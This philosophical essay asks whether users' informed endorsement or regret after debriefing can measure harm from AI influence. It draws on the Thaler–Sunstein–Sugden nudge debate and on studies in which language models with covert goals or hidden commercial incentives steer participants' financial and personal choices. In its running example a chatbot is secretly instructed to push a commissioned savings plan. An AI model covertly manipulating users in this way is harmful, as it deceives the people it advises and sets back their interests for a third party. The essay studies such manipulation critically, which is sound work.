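# "As judged by themselves": endorsement and regret as measures of harm from AI influence

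## The standard and the question it suggests

The "as judged by themselves" standard holds that anyone who steers other people's choices should leave them better off by their own judgement. Thaler and Sunstein proposed it for public policy in *Nudge* (2008), with settings such as school cafeterias and retirement saving in mind. It is now relevant to conversational AI. Researchers can measure fairly precisely how far a chatbot changed someone's opinion or purchase and still be unable to tell whether the change harmed that person. One way to find out is to explain to people afterwards what happened and ask whether they stand by the change.

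Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her choose between two savings plans. One grows slowly and rarely loses value, while the other might double her money or halve it. She doesn't know that the company running the chatbot earns a commission on the risky plan and has instructed the chatbot to push it. She leaned towards the steady plan before the conversation, but afterwards she picks the risky one. Did the chatbot harm her, and who should judge whether it did?

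Several people could claim the right to answer. A financial adviser might call the choice a mistake, given her age and income. A researcher running the conversation as an experiment might have decided in advance that the risky plan was the bad one. The saver might answer for herself, once she has been told about the commission. Their answers may differ. Someone with a secure job and thirty years to go until retirement may have good reason to prefer the risky plan, and may still prefer it after learning how she came to choose it.

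### Harm as a mark of manipulation

The question of harm arises because harm is one of the features people have tried to use to distinguish manipulation from ordinary influence. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier definitions and identified four such features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive exists when influencing the person would raise the score that the system receives in training. Intent is present if the system can be understood as planning how its behaviour will serve some objective, whether or not it has a mind. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Their main concern was manipulation that no designer had planned, whereas in the savings case the company wants it and has written it into the instructions. But the savings case clearly involves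 covertness, because the saver doesn't know about the commission.

Harm is on the list because the other features alone cover too much. Software that chooses the order of maths exercises for a student has an incentive to change what the student believes, and would be useless if it didn't. Many systems count as covert simply because their users do not understand how they work. Some researchers accept this and class all intentional influence by an AI system as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues object that almost any system in contact with people will influence them, and that people can meaningfully consent to influence, as when someone asks a recommender system to get her to learn more mathematics.

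Harm has its own difficulties as a criterion. Through inertia, countries where people are organ donors unless they opt out get far more registrations than countries where people must opt in. One might call this beneficial manipulation, or argue that it is still harmful because it bypasses people's deliberation.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) deal with this by distinguishing two kinds of harm. On their account, manipulation always does process harm, because it subverts the target's capacity to reason. It does outcome harm only if it changes a belief or an action in a way that runs against the target's self-interest. So if the chatbot exploited one of the saver's biases, it did her process harm whatever happens to her money. Whether it did outcome harm depends on where her interest lay. The distinction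 also matters in law, because Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm".

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, likewise do not rely on harm alone. They treat it as a setback to someone's legitimate interests and consider it alongside autonomy and dignity, noting that a person can gain materially and still lose autonomy. This may be true of the saver if the risky plan doubles in value.

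### Who fixes the harm

All of this leaves somebody with the job of saying what the saver's interests are. Experimenters have mostly found ways to avoid asking her.

One way to study harm is to measure change as a proxy for it. In the finance task that Akbulut and colleagues ran, participants divided a hypothetical sum ($1,000 in the American version) between a stable, low-risk fund and a risky one with higher potential returns. They then talked for at least five exchanges to a model that had a covert goal, and divided the sum again. A control arm, a group randomly assigned to a condition without the influence under study, read information cards instead. These cards were slanted too, so the comparison isolates the effect of the conversation. The researchers also checked whether people would stake a small bonus on the strategy they had ended up with. But the model pushed some participants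 towards the risky fund and others towards the stable one, and the measure counts it as success whether the model talked a saver into a gamble or out of one. The researchers describe the measure as a proxy and reasonably point out that it would be unethical to do participants real harm in order to study it. Still, a belief shift, the difference between someone's ratings before and after the interaction, measures only change, and deciding whether the change is bad takes a further judgement.

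The other way is to build that judgement into the materials. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 participants scenarios with four options each. The researchers had designed one option as the best and the other three as harmful. For a fitness tracker shopper, the harmful options were an unusually cheap pre-order product with few or no reviews, a model above her budget with more features than she needed, and a tracker with a low upfront price whose subscription fees would eventually exceed her budget. In emotional scenarios, such as a quarrel with a close friend, active coping counted as the best option, and withdrawing, venting and self-blame as harmful ones. Some participants talked to an agent with a hidden incentive to promote one of the harmful options.

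An answer key is useful because it gives the same verdict for everybody and does not depend on the victims noticing anything, which matters because most participants who talked to the manipulative agents rated them helpful. It works because the scenario gives an imaginary user stated needs and a fixed budget, so "best" has a definite meaning. The woman with the savings has no such brief. Her tolerance for risk is partly a matter of taste, and a researcher who marks the risky plan as harmful has decided that matter for her. Carroll and colleagues think this problem is general, and that in realistic settings any line between harmful, neutral and beneficial changes in a person will be value-laden and often politically contentious.

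For recommender systems, they mention the alternative of asking users whether they approve of a change after it has occurred. This would tie manipulation to what people say they want. They don't claim that it eliminates value judgements. People may have some wishes about their own preferences that nobody ought to honour, and philosophers dispute whether one can compare a person's earlier and later selves in the way the method requires. But it does let the person affected, rather than the researcher, judge the change first, a point on which the debate over nudges is older and more developed than the one over AI.

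### Nudges, and the wording of the standard

Thaler and Sunstein open their book with an invented character, Carolyn, who runs the food service for a city's schools. She discovers that she can raise or lower consumption of many items by as much as a quarter just by rearranging the display. They call her a choice architect, meaning someone who designs the setting in which other people choose. Salespeople are choice architects too, as are doctors who describe alternative treatments. A nudge is any feature of the setting that predictably shifts behaviour without forbidding an option or much altering its cost, and that is easy to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level counts as a nudge, but banning junk food does not. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, an essay on the same theory, gives an example from car parks, where the exit gate stays shut until the driver takes back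 her credit card, so fewer drivers leave it behind.

Carolyn has to put the food in some order, and any order will influence the children. Her friends suggest choosing the order that makes the students best off, a random order, the order that matches what the students would pick on their own, the one that maximises profit, or the one that favours whichever suppliers offer the largest bribes. The savings chatbot is a case of the last option. Whether it is also a nudge is less clear. It forbids nothing and leaves the price of each plan alone, but unlike a cafeteria counter it can argue, answer objections and misstate facts, and Akbulut and colleagues class nudging as distinct from manipulation. Applying the standard to chatbots therefore stretches it, but only a little, since the original list included salespeople.

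Arranging the food for the students' own good is paternalism, which usually means acting on someone's behalf on the ground that their own judgement of their good is mistaken. Thaler and Sunstein accept the label but define it differently. On page 5 they call a policy paternalistic when it aims to steer people "in a way that will make choosers better off, as judged by themselves", with the last four words in italics. Readers usually take those four words as a limit on paternalism, but in the original they are part of the definition.

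Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, explained the combination with a satellite-navigation device. The driver chooses the destination and the device picks the route. This is paternalistic because the device's makers assume they know the way better than the driver does, but the paternalism applies only to means, not ends. A savings chatbot could work the same way. Suppose the saver says she needs a deposit for a house in four years, and the chatbot steers her to the steady plan because it suits that aim. If it instead steers her to the risky plan because of the commission, it serves the company's end rather than hers. Sunstein concedes that means and ends are sometimes hard to separate, and saving may be one of the harder cases, because a taste for risk could be part of what she wants or part of how she gets there.

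The economist Robert Sugden took the clause as a defence against the charge of paternalism and objected that, on its widest reading, it is no defence. Sunstein answered that he and Thaler embrace a mild paternalism, and that the clause is there "to discipline the content of paternalistic interventions". It stops choice architects from replacing the chooser's idea of a good life with their own. His easiest cases are people like Edna, a professor who thinks joining her university's retirement plan is a terrific idea but has never got around to it. When the university begins to enrol its staff automatically, Edna is free to leave the plan, but she stays in it and is glad.

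Sunstein's goal is welfare, and he treats people's own judgements as a good but imperfect test of whether a nudge has served it. This matters for anyone who wants to turn the standard into a measurement. Sunstein (2016), in *As Judged by Themselves*, had stated the presumption more strongly: if people believe that a nudge has made them worse off, there is an excellent chance that it has. He meant this for choices that put no third party at risk. If the saver were investing money she held for her children, her approval of the plan would be weaker evidence that it was good.

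### From the standard to a question

If a person's judgement is evidence about whether an influence did her good, a researcher can collect that evidence by asking her. But when the conversation ends, the saver still believes the advice was impartial, so her satisfaction with it is weak evidence. The researcher has to explain what happened before asking. Researchers who study manipulation already do this for ethical reasons, in a debriefing that tells participants what was done to them and why. Sabour and colleagues disclosed the aims of their study and the best option in every scenario. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a text and a compulsory comprehension quiz. Both groups debriefed participants after the last measurement. A researcher could ask one more question after the debriefing to learn how the saver judges what happened to her.

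In the savings case, the researcher would record which plan the woman favours, let her talk to the chatbot, and record her choice. The researcher would then debrief her, explaining that the company earns a commission on the risky plan, that it told the chatbot to push that plan, and which tactics the chatbot used in the conversation. Finally, the researcher would ask, "Do you endorse or regret this change?"

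Endorsement is a person's approval, after the event, of a change that an influence made in her choice or belief. It is informed endorsement if she gives it after learning how and why somebody influenced her. Regret is her later judgement or feeling that she should have chosen or believed otherwise. The two are not exact opposites, since she may be indifferent and report neither. She may also be content with the change but angry about the method, so the wording of the question has to make clear which she is judging.

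Recent experiments on AI advice use versions of this design. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose between keeping a book and taking a cash bonus, then chose again after a debriefing on which products had been sponsored. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants rated the advice they had received for accuracy, balance, bias and helpfulness, and said whether they planned to act on it. They answered the same five questions again after learning of the agent's hidden incentive. Neither procedure uses the word "endorse". The book study infers approval from what participants choose after the debriefing, and the other study from what they say about the advice and their plans.

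The wording in *Nudge* doesn't specify which self judges, when, or on what information, so whoever designs such a question has to decide.

The judge could be the actual saver, with her habits and blind spots, or an idealised version of her. Directly after the "as judged by themselves" clause, Thaler and Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Researchers cannot survey the idealised saver, because no real person meets those conditions.

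Her judgement may also depend on when she is asked. She preferred the steady plan before the conversation and the risky one just after it. In a year, with the market up or down, she may think differently again. Sunstein himself asks whether the judgement before the nudge or the one after it should count, and what to do when the nudge has made people like a result they would not have sought.

He also asks whether one should go by people's actual judgements, which may be uninformed, or by what they would think if they knew everything relevant. A debriefing falls between the two. It might reveal the commission but not the fees on the risky plan, or the fact that most savers who never used the chatbot chose the steady one. A debriefing like the one Sabour and colleagues gave would also tell her which plan the researchers considered best, so her answer would partly reflect their opinion.

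## Sugden's objection: the actual person's judgement or an error-free one's

Thaler and Sunstein never settle whether the actual saver or an idealised version of her should be the judge. As Sugden argued in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), they switch between the two when they write "as judged by themselves", and much of their book's persuasive force comes from the switch.

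Sugden attacks only one argument for nudges, the claim that people themselves want to make the choices that nudges steer them towards. Thaler and Sunstein make this claim repeatedly, and Thaler later wrote that the two of them just want to reduce "what people would themselves call errors". Sugden does not address other defences, such as that a nudge towards salad makes people healthier whatever they believe, or that other people bear part of the cost of their illnesses. He also leaves open whether paternalism is justified.

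### Errors that only the planner can see

The clause seems to commit a planner to deferring to people's own judgements of what is good for them. Two people in the same position may then judge differently without either being wrong, and the planner has to respect both judgements even if she shares neither. To do that, she has to find out what the judgements are, and she can't simply infer them from people's choices, because Thaler and Sunstein's argument is that people often choose badly.

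Sugden thinks the obvious solution, and the one Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* suggests, is to ask what an idealised version of each person would choose. That choice reveals the person's latent preference, which is what they would supposedly prefer if free of error, inattention and weak self-control. The planner must then work out these preferences and arrange the cafeteria, or the pension scheme, to satisfy them.

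Working out what people would choose if they made no errors requires knowing which choices are errors, and Sugden complains that nobody has offered a way to tell that doesn't depend on one's own opinion of what people should choose. His main example is a passage on obesity in *Nudge*. Thaler and Sunstein report that nearly 20 per cent of Americans are obese and that obesity raises the risk of heart disease and diabetes. They conclude that not all Americans can be choosing the diet that is best for them. They infer that people have made mistakes from an outcome they consider plainly bad, without identifying a mistake in any obese person's reasoning. Their only evidence of what overeaters think is that many will pay others to help them make better decisions, and Sugden assumes that this is true of only a small minority of obese people.

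A researcher could treat the saver the same way, reasoning that nobody with her income would take the risky plan if she were thinking clearly, so the chatbot must have left her worse off by her own judgement. The actual saver can't rebut this, because the researcher can count any disagreement as a further sign that she isn't thinking clearly. With the answer key that Sabour and colleagues used, readers can at least tell whose judgement it records.

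Thaler and Sunstein also mention a person who eats a high-fat diet for years and gets no warning until the heart attack. They use the example to show that people may need a nudge where experience teaches them nothing. Sugden names this person Bill and presumes that Bill thinks he is eating sensibly. An outsider might fairly say that Bill had seen enough evidence to know better, but that is the outsider's judgement. Before the heart attack Bill would not have called his diet an error, so he had no wish to be nudged off it.

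Sunstein's distinction between means and ends offers a partial answer. If Bill wants a long life and is wrong about fat, a nudge towards leaner food serves an end he already has. But Bill also enjoys his food. He has never had to decide, knowing the facts, how much of that enjoyment he would give up for a lower risk, and the planner would have to decide for him.

### Errors that people admit

Sugden finds another reading of the clause in a story about a dinner party. Thaler had put out a large bowl of cashew nuts before the meal. His guests were eating them so fast that they would have spoiled their appetites, so he took the bowl to the kitchen, and they thanked him. Anyone could have gone to the kitchen for more, so this was a nudge. Their thanks suggest that they had wanted to stop even while eating.

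The preference here belongs to the actual guest, not to an imagined error-free version of her. She endorses it in circumstances that one can specify without first deciding what she ought to prefer. Sugden suggests a cool emotional state in which she reflects on her own welfare. In some sense she still acknowledges the preference while she fails to act on it, a failure philosophers call akrasia. Thaler and Sunstein's dieter Tom may be another example. He goes to a business dinner intending to drink only one glass of wine and skip dessert, but does neither.

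Sugden accepts that in such cases people do want the choice they are steered towards, but he objects that the cases are too few to support the policies in the book. A person who acts on the information she has, and reasons as well as she can, doesn't think she is acting against her better judgement. So this reading covers neither Bill nor the rare and difficult decisions, such as choosing a college, that Thaler and Sunstein consider especially good candidates for nudging. The saver's decision is of that kind too. She picked the risky plan because she believed the advice, not because she gave in to temptation.

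Even with cake, where temptation seems the natural explanation, Sugden doubts that people would offer it. He imagines Jane, a healthy but seriously overweight customer who knows what dieticians recommend and usually takes the cream cake anyway. Suppose a questionnaire gave her a list of reasons and asked which best explained her choice. One is a confession: she always goes in resolved not to have cake and can't resist when she sees it. The rest are defences:

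- She gets a lot of pleasure from rich food and has no great wish to live to a great age.
- She will eat better in a few years.
- Most people she knows eat just as much fat and sugar.
- Her grandparents were thin and died young, or else were fat and lived long.
- The experts keep changing their advice.
- She puts on weight whatever she eats.

Psychologists could find a familiar bias behind almost every item. The promise to reform later looks like procrastination, and in the remark about her grandparents Jane gives family experience too much weight against statistics. But she admits to a failure only in the confession. In the others she says that she knows what she is doing and that the expert advice doesn't fit her case. Sugden guesses that most people would rather not explain their behaviour as error, and so would seldom choose the confession.

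Sugden also rewrites the confession so that it no longer admits a fault. In this version, Jane has resolved not to eat cake very often, but has it when she is in the mood because she doesn't believe in being obsessive about resolutions. An observer might call this a rationalisation, but a sensible person can value spontaneity. Sugden argues that if Jane stands by her answer while calmly filling in a questionnaire, nobody is entitled to say that eating cake goes against her own judgement.

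The questionnaire is a thought experiment, and Sugden says he bases his estimate of how people would answer on casual social experience and general knowledge of psychology. His claim that the second reading covers few cases depends on this estimate, but his point that the two readings cover different cases does not.

### The inner rational agent

The more theoretical part of the objection concerns whether latent preferences exist at all. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that economists who look for them assume a peculiar model of a human being, in which a perfectly rational agent with stable preferences sits inside a psychological shell. The shell passes on information badly, miscalculates, and sometimes fails to carry out the agent's decisions. The planner tries to work out what the inner agent wants and provide it. Thaler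 and Sunstein contrast real people with "Econs", their word for the flawless choosers of economics textbooks, but on this analysis they too treat a real person as an Econ whose psychology causes errors.

The problem arises with context-dependent preferences, which change with how the options are presented. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug first and said at what prices they would sell it back. Both groups could go home with either a mug or the money, yet the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Being told that a mug is already yours seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much. But Infante and colleagues point out that this does not settle whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

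The same problem arises with risk, which is how the saver's two plans differ. Infante and colleagues consider the Allais paradox, in the version discussed by the statistician Leonard Savage. In one situation, a person chooses between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In another, she chooses between an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million. Many people prefer the certain sum in the first situation and the chance of $2.5 million in the second.

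Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, rules out this pair of preferences. Let u stand for the value the person places on each sum. If she prefers the certain $500,000, then

u(500,000) > 0.10 u(2,500,000) + 0.89 u(500,000) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(500,000) from both sides gives

0.11 u(500,000) > 0.10 u(2,500,000) + 0.01 u(0).

Adding 0.89 u(0) to both sides then gives the condition for preferring the 11 per cent chance of $500,000 in the second situation. So she should choose the smaller prize both times or the larger prize both times, but the theory doesn't determine which.

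Savage made the paradoxical choices himself. He then redescribed all the gambles as draws from the same hundred lottery tickets and switched to the gamble with the smaller prize in the second situation, saying that he had corrected an error. He was content with the preferences he reached, but Infante and colleagues see no reason to believe that his was the one correct way to resolve the conflict. Somebody else might reflect just as carefully and give up the certain $500,000 instead. If Savage's theory didn't determine how much risk he should want, a planner can hardly use it to discover how much risk the saver really wants.

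Some mistakes can be identified without knowing a person's tastes. Energy suppliers sell the same product at different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues allow that it is reasonable to call this a mistake, because the options can be ranked by price alone. If the chatbot had steered the saver to a fund identical to its rival except for a higher fee, a researcher could say, with little need to ask her, that it had harmed her. But a steady plan and a risky one can't be ranked without consulting her tastes.

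Infante and colleagues ask whether people's choices would still depend on presentation if a planner could remove every error. They imagine Joe, who takes whichever of the cake and the fruit has the better place on the counter, and SuperReasoner, who shares Joe's tastes and feelings but has the intelligence of Einstein, the self-control of Gandhi and a memory of everything ever published. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If there were a formula for weighing one against the other, he could apply it. But neither behavioural economics nor the theory of rational choice gives a reason to think there is one.

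If SuperReasoner's reasons don't settle the choice between cake and fruit, he makes no mistake by taking what is in front of him, as Joe does. The cafeteria director then still doesn't know which display would suit Joe's latent preferences. Even if a rational being must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner could rank cake and fruit arbitrarily, and that wouldn't show that Joe had the same ranking all along.

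This argument shows that error-free choices could vary with presentation, but not how often they would. SuperReasoner would avoid an option that was worse in every way the person cares about, wherever it was placed on the counter. The argument matters most for choices between different kinds of goods, such as pleasure and health, or growth and security.

### Sunstein's reply

Sunstein did not defend latent preferences at length. He stood by the clause as a limit on paternalism, and tried to show that in a great many cases one can apply it without a theory of an inner self, because people have a clear aim before anyone nudges them. Besides Edna and her retirement plan, he describes Luke, who has heart disease and wants to take his medicines but sometimes forgets. Luke is glad of his doctor's text reminders. Meredith wants to lose some weight, and after a new law puts calorie counts on menus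 she sometimes picks a lighter dish.

In a second group of cases, the chooser knows she has a self-control problem. Ted smokes, wishes he had never started, and quits after the government puts graphic pictures of disease on the packets. Joan drinks more than she would like, and cuts down after her university publicises that four out of five students drink no more than twice a month. Both would have welcomed help beforehand and are happy with it afterwards. Sunstein separates these from harder cases in which the nudge itself creates the preference.

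Sunstein also tested Sugden's guess that people seldom admit to weak self-control. He asked about 200 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, whether they agreed that they had self-control issues. Fifty-five per cent somewhat agreed, 15 per cent strongly agreed and 22 per cent disagreed. He called the survey preliminary but took it as a sign that Sugden was wrong.

In his 2017 reply to Sunstein, Sugden accepts the cases of Luke, Meredith and the rest but objects to the survey. The question began by telling respondents that "many people believe" they have a self-control issue, and mentioned eating, smoking, drinking and saving. Sugden notes that this opening is itself a nudge, much like the one that persuaded Joan to drink less. The question also set a very low bar, since any issue in any part of life counted, however small.

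Sugden proposed looking instead at how many people use devices to restrain themselves. According to a news report, a British betting firm had given its 2.7 million online users a "panic button" that let them lock themselves out of their accounts for a time, and about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one in 900, were being locked.

Neither figure establishes how common these admitted problems are. It is easy to agree with a leading question, so 70 per cent is probably too high an estimate of the share of people who would welcome help with a particular habit. The betting figure is too low, because it covers only one week and leaves out everyone who regrets their gambling but never presses the button. Neither figure covers people who, like the saver, were misled and had no lapse to admit.

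The dispute over prior aims matters more for the saver than for Luke, Meredith and Edna, who can each say what they wanted before the nudge. She had only a leaning towards the steady plan, which might have been a settled preference or a first impression.

### Approving of nudges and wanting them

Sugden's title asks whether people want to be nudged, and Sunstein replied that surveys had largely answered the question. One of them, *A World-Wide Consensus on Nudging?* (Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber, 2017), used national samples from eight countries, including Brazil, China, Russia and South Africa, and found strong majorities in favour of nudges in nearly all of them.

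In his reply to Sunstein, Sugden concedes that his title was ambiguous. A voter can approve of a policy because she thinks other people need it, and tolerate being nudged herself as a minor drawback. Her approval then doesn't show whether she wants the nudge for her own sake. Sunstein acknowledges the distinction but thinks people probably want to be nudged in both senses, citing Jung and Mellers (2016), *American attitudes toward nudges*, as evidence.

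In the larger of their two studies, Jung and Mellers asked 800 Americans to rate ten nudges on a scale from −3 (certain to oppose) to 3 (certain to support). Some participants read that a policy would help "you", others that it would help all members of society. The wording made almost no difference on average. When the text stressed benefits, nudges that supply information scored 1.74 in both versions, while default settings and the like scored 0.21 with "you" and 0.29 with society. The kind of nudge mattered far more. Information about a retirement savings plan had 88 per cent support, while a default that made it easier to enrol had 57 per cent. Participants saw the default settings as a greater threat to their autonomy.

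In *Public policy for thee, but not for me*, Cornwell and Krantz (2014) told some participants how a policy would work on "you" and others how it would work on "people". In the first study, with 85 participants and four policies, support was higher among those who read about "people". A second study, with 296 participants and 16 policies, also found higher support in that group, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale. Participants who read about "people" were also more likely to think the policies would succeed, and this belief accounted for the difference in support. The researchers conclude that people think others are easier to influence than they are themselves.

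The result is less reliable for savings. Participants rated a proposal to tax part of people's income more heavily unless they put it in a retirement account. In the first study, this policy produced the widest gap of the four, 3.40 for "people" against 2.16 for "you". In the second, it scored slightly higher with "you", 3.05 against 2.78. Like several others on the list, the policy is also a tax and not a nudge, so some participants may simply have disliked paying.

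Sugden's reply to Sunstein identifies a limit to what Jung and Mellers can show, and it applies to both studies. Every participant judged a policy that would affect everyone, and changing a pronoun doesn't make that a question about what she wants done to her. Gold, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Do people support nudges as a method to change their own behavior?*, came closer by asking people to assess interventions aimed at their own health and wellbeing. They varied whether the method was transparent or opaque, and whether researchers, government policy-makers or advertisers had designed it. The opaque and advertiser conditions are close to the case of the saver, who learns in a debriefing that the method was hidden and its designer was commercial. But someone can find a method acceptable in general and still regret the choice it led her to make, so researchers also need to ask about that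 choice.

### Verdict or evidence

Suppose the saver, fully briefed, says she is glad she took the risky plan. On one view, that settles the matter, because her judging herself better off is what makes her better off, at least when deciding whether anyone harmed her. On another view, her welfare is something further, such as how her life actually goes, and her judgement is good evidence of it.

Sunstein takes the evidential view, but Sugden, in his reply, finds both views in Sunstein's writing. Sunstein writes that people's own judgements are the lodestar for choice architects, and in the next sentence that welfare is. If welfare is the aim, the most competent judge of it should decide. Usually that will be the person herself, but it could in principle be a planner with expert advice, and then Thaler and Sunstein would be claiming to know best after all. To fix this, Sugden suggests a rule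 that choice architects must follow people's own judgements. The reliability of those judgements would justify the rule, but choice architects would not check it in each case.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose views Infante and colleagues discuss, holds that satisfying someone's preferences usually contributes to her well-being but does not constitute it. Preferences are evidence of what is good for people because people tend to choose with reasonable beliefs about it. For Hausman, that evidence weakens when those beliefs are false, when the person knowingly acts against her own interest, or when some psychological quirk has distorted the preference. The saver's choice before the debriefing rested on a false belief about who was advising her, which is enough to make it weak evidence.

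The evidential view seems more plausible for a choice like the saver's. People do misjudge their own interests, and a woman who is pleased with her plan because she has misread its fees is not better off for being pleased. But if evidence can be outweighed, somebody has to decide when, and that falls to the researcher. Measuring happiness instead doesn't avoid the problem, because Infante and colleagues note that people's ratings of their own happiness also shift with whatever they are attending to. Sugden's repair helps because it is a rule for conduct, so a researcher can believe that the saver might be wrong and still commit in advance to counting her answer.

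### What the question to an AI user relies on

Asking the saver whether she endorses or regrets the change elicits the actual person's judgement. Her answer fits Sugden's description, in his discussion of akrasia, of a preference that someone really endorses in circumstances that others can specify independently. Here those circumstances are the debriefing, when she has finished talking to the chatbot, knows about the commission, and is under no pressure to buy.

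The saver's case otherwise differs from Sugden's self-control cases. The cashew eaters knew while they were eating that they wanted to stop, whereas the saver had no such thought when she picked the risky plan. Like Bill, she had the wrong information. Sugden objected to experts who say what Bill would choose if he understood fat, because they are guessing on behalf of someone who doesn't exist. A researcher who tells the saver about the commission doesn't have to guess, because the saver can then say what she makes of it. Sugden thought cases of misinformation could be handled only by appeal to a hypothetical chooser, but this method handles them by changing what the real chooser knows.

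This works only for errors that a debriefing can correct. It can't give her unlimited cognitive ability, and the researcher still chooses which facts to disclose. Her judgement also comes after the event. Regretting the plan now doesn't show that she chose it against her own judgement, just as Bill's regret in hospital doesn't show that he had wanted someone to change his diet. To describe the harm accurately, researchers should say that she rejects the choice now that she knows how it came about.

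A researcher who dismisses a participant's endorsement because the choice seems foolish, supposing that the participant would have regretted it had they really understood, is relying on the error-free judge's verdict again. This repeats the obesity argument by treating a bad outcome as proof of a mistake. The researcher needs a test of error that doesn't depend on the answer. The comprehension quiz that Akbulut and colleagues attached to their debriefing could provide one. If the saver fails a quiz about the commission, the researcher has a reason to discount her endorsement, and would have had the same reason to discount her regret.

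## Approval that the influence itself produced

Even if the saver passes a quiz about the commission and endorses the risky plan with full understanding, the researcher may learn very little from her answer. A debriefing corrects her beliefs but doesn't undo any change the chatbot made to her tastes. If half an hour of talk about missed opportunities has made her keener on risk, she will judge the risky plan by that new taste and approve of it. Had the chatbot spent the half hour on pensioners who lost their savings, she might have been just as pleased with the steady plan.

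### Glad either way

In his 2017 comment on Sugden, Sunstein accepts that the "as judged by themselves" standard is harder to apply when a person approves of whichever outcome somebody steered her to. His clearest example is Mary, whom an automatic enrolment rule places in a Bronze health insurance plan. Bronze is cheaper than Silver or Gold, but it covers less and leaves her to pay more herself before the cover begins. Once enrolled, Mary likes Bronze best and doesn't want to change. Had the rule put her in Gold, she would have liked Gold best and wanted to keep it.

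Thomas has a serious illness and can't decide whether to have an operation that carries both benefits and risks. His doctor advises him to have it, stressing how much he has to lose if he doesn't, and Thomas follows the advice. In a parallel world, the doctor advises against the operation, stressing how much he has to lose if he has it, and Thomas follows that advice too.

Mary and Thomas seem to have had no view of their own at first, but Gretchen and Jonathan did. Gretchen knowingly ate high-calorie meals in her employer's cafeteria and liked them a lot. Then her employer made salads and fruit the most visible options, and now she eats those and likes them a lot. Sunstein stipulates that she has no behavioural bias, so nobody can explain her old lunches as a mistake. Jonathan used to call friends and do business by phone while driving to work. Vivid warnings stopped him, and now he can't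 imagine why anyone would use a phone while driving.

Jonathan's case is the least troubling, partly for reasons that have little to do with his approval. Phoning while driving endangers other people, and the warnings gave him true information about it.

To state the structure, let A and B be two outcomes, and let r(X; A) be how highly a person rates outcome X after an influence has steered her to A. Mary's case is then

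r(A; A) > r(B; A) and r(B; B) > r(A; B).

Influences A and B would each produce a self that ranks that influence above the other, so Mary's approval doesn't identify one as better. Edna, whose university enrolled her in its retirement plan, wanted the plan beforehand. She would rank it above having no plan whether or not the university had enrolled her, so her approval does identify one option as better.

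A pattern like Mary's can arise without a persuader. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review the psychology of preference and report that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. The saver, who only leaned towards the steady plan, fits that description.

How much this matters depends on how strong the pattern is. Suppose 95 per cent of people are glad of their plan when it is the better one for them, and 85 per cent are glad when it is the worse one. A researcher who starts from even odds and learns that Mary is glad should raise the probability that she has the better plan to 95/(95 + 85), or about 53 per cent. If Mary is unhappy, the probability that she has the worse plan rises to 15/(15 + 5), or 75 per cent. Approval is therefore weak evidence when nearly everyone approves, much weaker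 than disapproval.

Sunstein answers that the standard still rules out outcomes people dislike once they have them. If Gretchen hated the salad, the new counter would violate the standard. Several outcomes may still meet it, and to choose among them he sees "no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis", meaning a direct inquiry into how well each outcome serves people. He also suggests looking at what informed people typically select when they have to choose actively.

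The "as judged by themselves" standard becomes a weaker filter as the influence gets stronger. A clumsy choice architect fails it because she leaves some people resentful, but one who could make people like anything would always pass. Sunstein himself is uneasy about this and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where Winston Smith has come to love Big Brother. He still maintains that, for subjective welfare, it matters a good deal whether people approve of the outcome afterwards.

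His fallback works better for some choices than for others. What informed people pick is a reasonable guide to choosing health insurance, because people can compare premiums with likely medical bills. It is a poorer guide for the saver, because other people's choices between a steady plan and a risky one reflect their tolerance for risk, not hers. A direct inquiry into welfare again relies on an outsider to judge what is good for the person.

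### Thomas meets the opposite framing

Sunstein's cases assume that the approval lasts, and Sugden objects that this assumption is unjustified. When Thomas accepts his doctor's advice, he is thinking about the operation in the frame the doctor gave him, so he thinks he is deciding correctly. But if, shortly before the operation, he reads a medical website that uses the opposite frame, he may wish he had chosen differently.

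Sunstein describes a nudge as replacing one preference with another, whereas Sugden thinks Thomas's preference never changed. In his account, Thomas was always disposed to favour the operation when attending to its benefits and to reject it when attending to its risks, and the doctor only determined which disposition came into play. In the notation above, Sunstein makes Thomas's rating depend on the influence Thomas has undergone, while Sugden makes it depend on c, the context in which somebody asks him, written r(X; c). Asking "afterwards" doesn't specify c. Applying the standard therefore requires choosing between the judgements Thomas makes in different contexts, and his own judgement can't settle that choice because it varies with the context. Sugden concludes that Thaler and Sunstein need latent preferences after all, and so face the problems he finds in that idea.

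Whether approval survives a change of context is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs across the four cases. Thomas's decision depends on which facts he is attending to at the time, so a website could easily change it. Jonathan could read an article defending hands-free calls and still leave his phone in his bag. Mary might waver if a friend praised Gold, or she might never think about insurance again. Sugden's example shows that later approval can be unstable, not that it always is.

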